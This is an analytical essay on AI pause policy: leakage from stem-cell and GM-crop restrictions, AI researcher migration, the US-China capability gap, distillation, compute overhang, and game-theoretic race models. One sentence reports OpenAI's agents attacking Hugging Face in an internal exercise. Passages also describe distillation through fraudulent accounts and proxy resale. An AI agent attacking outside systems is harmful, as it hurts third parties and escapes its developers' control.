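Aaron Levine surveyed American scientists for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). According to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as those in other biomedical fields to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year. However, not every offer leads to a move, and scientists in a fashionable field get offers anyway. A few prominent scientists did leave, but one of them, Roger Pedersen, had decided to move from San Francisco to Cambridge before Bush announced the limit. The addresses on scientists' papers suggest that moves abroad rose slightly in 2003, but the rise soon reversed and could have been chance.

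Many of the offers came from inside the United States. California made 34 per cent of the offers to stem-cell scientists and 11 per cent of the offers to other biomedical researchers. Its voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in November 2004, and several other states set up smaller programmes. Vakili and colleagues put state funding at $250 million in 2007. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. Restricting federal money may therefore have led the states to spend more than the federal government did.

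This was leakage within the country, and it concentrated the work in a few places. California produced 30 per cent of American papers and Massachusetts 12 per cent. State money cannot have started the recovery, because New Jersey, the first state to award grants, did so only in December 2005. State money probably helped sustain the recovery, since output rose after 2007 in the states that paid early and fell in states that never paid. Levine also argues that the limit cut the National Institutes of Health off from the most advanced work and reduced its influence over policy. A government that stops paying for research can no longer attach conditions to that money, which could raise the risk weight even if nobody leaves the country.

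Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several scientists called the field strategic partly because the United States was reluctant to pursue it.

Countries that restricted the research itself, rather than one source of funding for it, lost much more. Vakili and colleagues count ten such countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Together they contributed 11 per cent of papers on embryonic stem cells, but 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells over the same period. Public opinion in those countries might have discouraged the work even without a law, but the large contrast with the United States suggests that scientists can get around a funding limit far more easily than a prohibition.

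### Europe's moratorium on new crops

From October 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. A group of governments refused to let applications through until the EU had stricter rules, though no law banned approvals. Existing approvals remained valid, and Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004) lists 18 modified organisms that already had one. Companies could still field-test new crops.

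A government can stop a good deal of research without restricting it, by closing the market for the result. Requests to start field trials of genetically modified crops in Europe fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, according to a Nature Biotechnology article reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) attributes the fall mainly to the moratorium on approving new crops. A new crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop, and field trials are an expensive step towards approval, so there is little reason to pay for them if approval is unlikely.

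Two-thirds of large companies had cancelled at least one GM project, according to Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003). Companies and institutes cited low public acceptance and an uncertain market as well as the unclear legal situation, and only about 22 per cent of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason.

Trials of GM crops in the EU didn't recover when the rules became clearer. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported that the EU expected another surge after its revised directive took effect in October 2002. GMWatch's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reports that the decline continued in most member states, partly because people feared that protesters would destroy the crops. The European Commission (2008) counted 2,244 notifications since 1991, 1,813 of them under the old directive. The other 431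 came over roughly six years, or about 70 a year.

It is harder to say how much of the work moved. The United States ran 900 to 1,100 trials a year, but it counts them differently and had its own reasons for growth. In the best-known relocation, the German company BASF announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing crops solely for the European market. It blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians, and kept research sites in Berlin and Ghent. The moratorium had ended eight years earlier, so it can have been only one of the causes.

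### When other countries copy a restriction

Europe's caution also spread. According to Lheureux and Menrad, Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg, France and Greece began the moratorium in June 1999, and Germany and Belgium joined later. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American food aid containing genetically modified maize. Its government cited health risks, and officials also worried that modified seed would get into local crops and endanger exports to Europe. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in North America after farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan might reject their harvest.

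The leakage rate falls when other countries copy a limit. If a limit ends 100 units of work at home, causes 30 more in one country and leads another to give up 20, the rate is 0.1 instead of 0.3. But other governments have to want to copy it, and they had less reason to copy the American rule on stem-cell research than the European rule on food. A South Korean laboratory lost nothing by ignoring the American rule, which covered American grants, while a Zambian farmer who ignored the European rule could lose customers. Furman and colleagues found that few countries made radical changes to their stem-cell policies at the time of Bush's decision or because of it.

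Some countries resisted Europe's moratorium despite the size of its market. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which already grew genetically modified crops on a large scale, challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006. They had reason to resist because they had an industry to protect, while countries without one could follow Europe with little economic loss.

A ban on training AI models would resemble the stem-cell limit if it applied only to domestic developers. It would be closer to the crop moratorium if the country also refused to buy forbidden models from abroad. The Sanders–Casar bill would do this by prohibiting anyone from acquiring or distributing such models. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would then have a reason to comply, but those who could do without American customers, or whose governments wanted the technology for military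 use, would not.

### How easily AI researchers move

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China, worked at American institutions in 2019, and had a paper that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Most stayed despite visa delays, a pandemic and government investigations of Chinese scientists, which suggests that American AI research had strong attractions. A training ban would remove one of the main attractions.

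Even a low rate of emigration can have a large effect, because a few people can found a frontier company. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, now one of the country's leading developers.

A Hoover Institution study by Johnston and Zegart (2026) traced the careers of 271 of the 356 people who wrote the main papers from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. It found that 53.5 per cent had never worked or studied outside China. China can therefore staff a leading laboratory largely with people who never left, so its developers could expand during an American ban without waiting for emigrants to return. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China, but this is a poor measure of how many Chinese researchers go home, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are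 likely to live there.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017 and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). If both figures are right, the number was still at 55 per cent of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the fall came in the last year. More researchers still arrive than leave, according to Fortune (2026).

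Many AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. Only 31 per cent of the researchers at American institutions in the 2019 NeurIPS sample had taken their first degree in the United States. Some foreign researchers need a job to keep their visas, so a ban that ended their projects could force them to leave even if they wanted to stay and work on something else. A government could reduce this effect by letting them stay while they looked for other work.

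### What researchers would take with them

Developers increasingly keep their methods to themselves. AlgeriaTech reports that companies released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose the size of their datasets or how long training took. Much of what a foreign competitor would like to know is therefore in internal documents and employees' memories. Some of it, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong, is probably not written down. Nobody seems to have measured how much is unwritten, but the more there is, the more one employee can transfer by moving abroad.

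A stem-cell biologist could resume work abroad with a modest laboratory and a supply of cells, but someone who trains frontier models needs tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies are short of chips, although export controls have encouraged China to develop its own. A new arrival at such a company would compete with existing staff for computing power. But an expert who knew how to train a model with half the computation would be most valuable where chips were scarcest. Emigration might therefore make each training run abroad more productive without adding many new ones.

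### Funding limits, training bans and publication bans

A limit on government funding would probably have little effect on frontier AI. Companies create more than 90 per cent of notable models, and American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Fortune. University researchers would be affected most, and they would probably respond as stem-cell scientists did, by finding other money, working with foreign partners or changing subject. This is the safest prediction here, because the stem-cell case is so similar and AI has even more private money than stem-cell research had.

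A training ban would leave no legal source of money for the forbidden work. Germany's and Japan's low shares of embryonic stem-cell research suggest that a prohibition reduces the work done at home. In the first few years, most researchers would probably stay and turn to making existing models cheaper, building products from them and testing new methods on small models. A smaller number would go abroad, and foreign developers would expand with staff they had trained themselves. But the small number of crop scientists who left is a poor guide to how many AI researchers would leave, because AI researchers are in greater demand and the crop scientists' work was still legal. More efficient methods developed at home could also weaken the ban over time, as they would weaken a compute threshold.

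Neither case involved a ban on publishing, so predictions about the effects of one rest mostly on reasoning. Research could continue at home, but foreign groups would have to repeat it, hire people who had done it, or learn from the finished models, for example by distillation. Because the largest American companies already withhold so much of their research, the ban would mainly affect universities and companies that release their work openly. Academics, whose careers depend on publishing, would have the strongest reason to leave or change subject. A ban that covered safety research would also keep useful precautions from foreign developers, making their work riskier. Exempting safety research would help, but someone would have to decide which papers qualified, and a method for understanding a model can also help improve it.

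## Whether rivals slow down when the leading country does

People who oppose an American slowdown usually assume that Chinese developers would keep their pace and take the lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

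The assumption that China would not slow down if the United States did is right only if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but cannot pass it. ChinaTalk instead compares them to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding just behind the leader, an effect it calls "drafting". If these comparisons hold, Chinese developers would slow down when American developers did, even without choosing to. The Chinese government has shown little sign of choosing to slow down. It rejected Amodei's proposal, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

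### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk starts from this average to estimate a gap of six to seven months. It suspects the true gap is about two months longer, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's estimate seems to leave out the extra two months.

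In 2026, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best Chinese ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV presents this as a general result, but the institute appears to have tested only cyber skills. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a joint American and British assessment of cyber skills that year put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 about six months behind, although Moonshot had claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones.

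The gap may have widened again since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap could grow to nine months, from an estimated three to six in September. Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips abroad and the outputs of American models. This doesn't contradict the British finding, which covers an earlier period and a narrower set of skills.

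All these figures are what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. For a pause, the forward-looking gap matters more, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as quickly as the leader did. A follower that depends on the leader's help could be seven months behind by the first measure and a year or more behind by the second once the help stops.

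### What a follower takes from the leader

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the way a leader's progress helps its rivals that has the best evidence. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of this stage by distilling the leader's model. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

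Chinese companies seem to use distillation on a large scale. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. These are accusations by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals, and several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

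The amount of computing power that distillation saves is less certain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the evidence patchy and guesses that a company can get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Small models cannot absorb everything a larger model can do. On a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other work, and their developers still need to do some reinforcement learning of their own. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

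American companies have begun to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent and may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that sells access to Claude through foreign proxies, where some sellers also offer their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives less protection when the model writes software, because its actions remain visible and a rival can run the code to see whether it works. AI research is mostly software work, so the skill most useful for building the next model may be among the hardest to protect from distillation.

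A follower can also use published methods. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. But leading companies now publish much less, and they also learn from followers. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Copying also takes time. A small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately might still need three months to train a model with it.

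Sometimes a follower benefits just from learning that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it had done so. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release where to direct their efforts. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. The leader may also influence which industry a follower enters. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source who believes DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

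Proven efficiency gains let a follower get more from its chips without repeating all the failed experiments that came first. The saving is limited, because MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

Followers can also buy some of the same training materials. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to check the result. Leading companies pay high prices for the newest ones, and the suppliers often sell them more widely for less a few months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same training. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* similarly suggests that being months behind can reflect delayed access rather than worse research. If American companies stopped ordering new environments,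 Chinese developers would have to commission their own from a domestic industry that Qian describes as still at a very early stage.

The remaining channels are theft and staff movement. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach of a major AI company, and consider such companies easier targets than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets. During a pause there would be fewer new secrets to steal, but the weights of existing models would be as valuable as before. Qian doesn't expect enough researchers to leave for China during a slowdown to matter, partly because Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. A complete stop would weaken that argument, since researchers in America could no longer work on frontier models.

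### The gap without fast-following

ChinaTalk's estimate that China would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind relies on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Adding 6.5 to the observed gap of about seven months gives ChinaTalk's figure. ChinaTalk's author thinks the total benefit to China is probably somewhat larger, because it also includes the other channels.

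A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is worth about two doublings, or four times as much computing power. That agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, though both estimates rely partly on the same experiments. Saif Khan has also estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he worked with the Institute for Progress on *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), so his estimate is probably not an independent check.

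The result is sensitive to the ratio of computing power. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine times. If each doubling adds 3.25 months, that would produce a lead of 10.3 months, and fast-following would explain only about three months of Chinese progress instead of 6.5. The ratios may differ because they count different chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, but those figures cover whole countries.

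The gap might also be small because Chinese researchers use their chips better, in which case that part of their progress would continue during an American pause. ChinaTalk doubts this, and follows Epoch AI in arguing that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and probably have the best staff. *America First* also argues that Chinese companies might not take over if American progress slowed, but admits that its evidence for the link is mostly "a few interesting tweets".

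### A six-month pause

Suppose that the leader is seven months ahead and stops for six months. If the follower continues at full speed, it makes six months of progress and the lead shrinks to one month. If it continues at half speed, it makes three months of progress and the lead is still four months. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. In general, if G is the lead at the start, T the length of the pause and v the follower's speed as a fraction of its normal speed, the remaining lead is

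G − vT.

A follower that continues at full speed catches up with the paused leader after seven months, and one that slows to half speed catches up after 14. So even a follower that depends heavily on the leader would overtake it during a pause of several years.

ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese developers would progress at roughly half speed without American help. If they would be 13 to 14 months behind when working alone, they should need about that long to reach today's American level, instead of seven months. But this assumes that they lose all American help at once. In practice, they could keep distilling models released before the pause and learning from methods they had not yet copied. If they kept their normal speed for three months and then dropped to half, the American lead after six months would be 2.5 months.

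The estimates are less informative about what would happen after the follower caught up. A country that stays 13 months behind the leader is advancing just as fast. Once Chinese developers had replaced the American help with their own work, they might return to their earlier speed if their computing power kept growing.

Rivals might also slow down for domestic reasons. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Regulators might cause another delay when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which one American think tank expects by February 2027.

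### Limits on computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would eliminate a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, mainly because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A company that gives up half its chips therefore loses much less than half its lead.

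The table extends the Institute for Progress's figures to show this, at 3.25 months per doubling. It gives the eventual lead, since the gap would take time to change.

| Computing power that American developers keep | Ratio to Chinese developers | Lead without fast-following | Lead if fast-following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
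| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The last column assumes that a smaller lead leaves less to copy. If fast-following were always worth 6.5 months, American developers would lose their whole lead by giving up three-quarters of their computing power. China could also obtain more chips, though AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued that it could not make enough of its own to matter by 2027.

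Parrack thinks America can accept a limit of this kind because its real advantage is a lead of several years in computing power, not a few months in research. He would cap the computing power that companies use for research but let them continue to sell AI. American companies would still have the chips, and the government could raise the cap if China came too close. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly prefers pacing to a halt. He thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, but warns that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

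The more AI already speeds up research, the more progress a country gives up by limiting automated research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently studied this speedup at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If a rule halved the leader's speed and the follower kept its own, the follower would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. It would need longer if it had been moving quickly only because it was copying faster American progress.

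Other evidence suggests that people still do much of the important work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence from a new test that agents cannot yet automate AI research as a whole. Both findings are compatible with METR's, because a tool can double a researcher's output without being able to replace the researcher. But they make it less likely that a limit on automation would nearly halt American progress.

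### Longer delays before release

ChinaTalk also examines a slowdown in which developers test models for longer before release. It expects this to preserve the true gap with China, and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from.

Suppose American companies now release models as soon as they finish them, and Chinese models are seven months behind. If the Americans start waiting six months before each release and Chinese progress doesn't change, Chinese models will be only one month behind the best ones on sale. But if losing access to new models sets the Chinese back by six months, they will still be seven months behind the models on sale and 13 months behind the ones inside American companies. ChinaTalk uses a similar example, and stresses that the result depends on the assumption that fast-following is worth about six months.

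Delaying release is the most favourable case for the leader, but it slows dangerous development least. The companies would keep building stronger models and could use them for research before anyone outside had tested them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal exercise, so a delay in release would not have prevented the attack. ChinaTalk itself says that a delay is not pacing, though a government could combine it with limits on computing power.

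A long delay would also make unreleased models more attractive to thieves. A spy would gain more by copying the weights of a model six months ahead of anything on sale than by copying those of a model a week from release.

### The argument for saving the lead

A country that uses up its lead on an early pause won't have it later, when models are more dangerous. If the United States paused for six months now and China continued at full speed, the United States would have only one month of its lead left for caution at that point. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists the ability to restrain development when safety requires it as one of three things that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely. On this view, a lead is valuable because it gives a country that ability, and an early pause wastes the lead. A closer race would also put more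 pressure on American companies to cut their testing short.

Fist and colleagues therefore want to extend the American lead, to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. The problem is deciding when to use that lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better, in which case the country might never feel safe enough to slow down.

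Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a different reason for not saving the lead. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. If he is right about the time needed, the difference between one month and four after a pause matters little for solving the safety problem, though it would affect each side's bargaining power.

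A follower might also not remain a follower. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, because copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly help ByteDance take the lead. Chinese developers already have their own inventions, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while it runs. A long American pause would push other developers to follow Zhang's example, since there would be nothing new to copy. In the formula, v might start at a half and rise over the following years. Chinese developers' shortage of chips for experiments would slow this rise but probably not prevent it.

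Automated research might also make followers less dependent on the leader's models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) warns that Chinese companies keep what they gain from each distilled generation of models, just as AI may be about to speed up research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped in its own training. A pause by the leader would give followers time to develop models that can do good research.

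But automated research takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese companies have much less of it. Epoch AI expects automation to widen the gap, because the leading companies can run more copies of better models. That holds only while those companies are allowed to use the models. If American companies stopped research completely, even a small Chinese programme would have no American competition, whereas under a partial limit American companies might still do more research than Chinese ones. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against pacing.

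### Compute overhang

In the 2023 debate about a pause, opponents argued that a compute overhang would make AI more dangerous. Researchers learn to make models safe partly by studying each one before the next arrives, and a sudden jump in capability at the end of the pause would leave them without intermediate models to study.

The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power accumulates. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same rate, it increases by about 59 per cent during a six-month pause and more than sixfold during a two-year one. At 3.25 months of progress per doubling, developers could quickly regain about 2.2 months of the first pause and 8.7 months of the second, which would leave them about 3.8 and 15.3 months behind where they would otherwise have been. These estimates are rough because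 the 3.25-month figure comes from a comparison between countries and may not apply to a company that suddenly gets more chips.

On these figures, an overhang shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. Much of the progress in AI comes from better training methods, and computing power alone cannot make up for methods that nobody discovered during the pause. If researchers kept improving methods on small models during the pause, developers could regain more of the lost time. At the extreme, if that research went as well as it would have without a pause, they could regain all of it, and AI would have advanced in a jump instead of steadily.

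Supporters of a pause can reply that the chips might never accumulate. Companies buy them because they expect to profit from better models, so a long ban would probably reduce orders unless companies needed the chips to run existing models. A short pause would hardly change orders already placed, but it would also produce only a small jump. The jump would be most sudden if companies kept buying chips to run existing models during a pause of several years, then switched them all to training when the law expired.

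The overhang would help the leader recover its position, so it is less of a problem for people mainly worried about China. An American lead of one month might grow back to about three months soon after the six-month pause in the example. A government could avoid the jump by raising the limit on computing power in steps, but the lead would then take longer to recover.

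## When it pays a country to stop alone, stop together or race

An American government might do better by stopping even if Chinese developers continued at full speed, or by racing even if they were willing to stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which option is better under given assumptions. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The models below treat each country or laboratory as a single player with fixed preferences, so the results depend heavily on the values assigned to winning, losing and catastrophe.

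### How much safety racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

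Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility and ranges from 0, when nobody minds who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with taking risks, because when capabilities vary widely, a team gains few places by dropping its precautions.

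Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win, so it gains esε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

s = μ/(en),

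with a maximum of 1. If e and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If hostility falls to 0.5, they both choose complete safety.

When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, which is just enough risk to make overtaking unattractive. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners.

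### What happens when one racer leaves

The formulas also give the chance of disaster before and after one of three teams drops out. The table uses two illustrative cases: a hostile race in which risk-taking matters a lot, and a milder one in which skill matters more.

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1: three teams | Two teams | e = 0.5, μ = 4: three teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 67% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
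| Only its own | 75% | 67% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Everyone's | 75% | 67% | 17.2% | 12.0% |

The remaining teams usually become more careful, except when skill matters and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best team is more likely to be weak when there are fewer teams.

These figures are based on the assumption that the departing team's capability is random. A ban in the United States would remove the leaders, which can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, everyone knows this, and e is 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the second team leaves, the lead grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50 per cent. If the leader leaves instead, the new leader is 0.1 ahead and the chance rises to 90 per cent.

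After an American ban, the danger would therefore depend on how closely matched the remaining developers were and how much they minded losing to one another. Several Chinese companies are closely matched, which is the worst case in this model if they are as hostile to each other as to the Americans. But a Chinese company might mind losing to another Chinese company much less than losing to an American one. With e at 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety.

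If only one developer remained, it would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety, but it might still be unsafe.

A developer with no rivals might still hurry to make money. The model also assumes that any developer can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, but nobody knows whether that is true of the risk of losing control of an AI.

### Rivals that are behind but not hopeless

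*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that learn as they race. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by chance in every round. It then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait and, if it deploys, how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, except at the top level of knowledge, where there is no risk of disaster. A disaster gives both states a utility of −1, while losing gives a state −e and winning gives it 0.

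How dangerous a race is often depends on the state that is behind. If hostility is moderate or that state's technology is weak, it waits until it catches up. If it is hostile and its technology gives it a real chance of winning, it deploys technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In such cases a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

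A temporary American pause would let China catch up, which could raise or lower the risk under this model. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they look more like the model's capable laggard than its hopeless one. If hostility is also high, catching up might make them more careful. If hostility is only moderate, a pause would turn a fairly safe race into a riskier one.

A permanent stop is different, since a state with no rival could wait until it reached the safe level. Stafford and his co-authors also tried a version of their model without a completely safe level, where even a lone developer would presumably run some risk whenever it deployed anything.

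The model also complicates the case for sharing safety research with countries that keep racing. In one example with low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they hold back. Research that reduced the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall risk by encouraging both states to deploy more powerful versions. Larger reductions would still help, as would any reduction when both states were already deploying their most powerful versions.

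### RAND's model of acceleration

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the choice between careful and accelerated development in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In the model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still develops AGI with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

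Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. If both countries are careful, each expects 70. A country that accelerates alone expects 82 − c, so it gains by accelerating if c is less than 12. In general, acceleration pays against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been careful. When c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does, so mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable.

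In this model, a country never gains by being careful when its rival accelerates. With the numbers above, it would expect 58 − c by being careful and 70 − c by accelerating too. The loss c is the same in both cases because we assume that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none, so the size of c doesn't affect the choice.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries earn income from ordinary AI products. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and c is 10. Mutual care is then stable if a careful country earns at least 0.22 more per round than it would by accelerating. If c is 15, mutual care is stable even if the careful country earns up to 0.33 less. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more this income matters. It supports mutual care only if careful development is profitable, but companies that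 release better models sooner usually seem to earn more.

### When stopping alone can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

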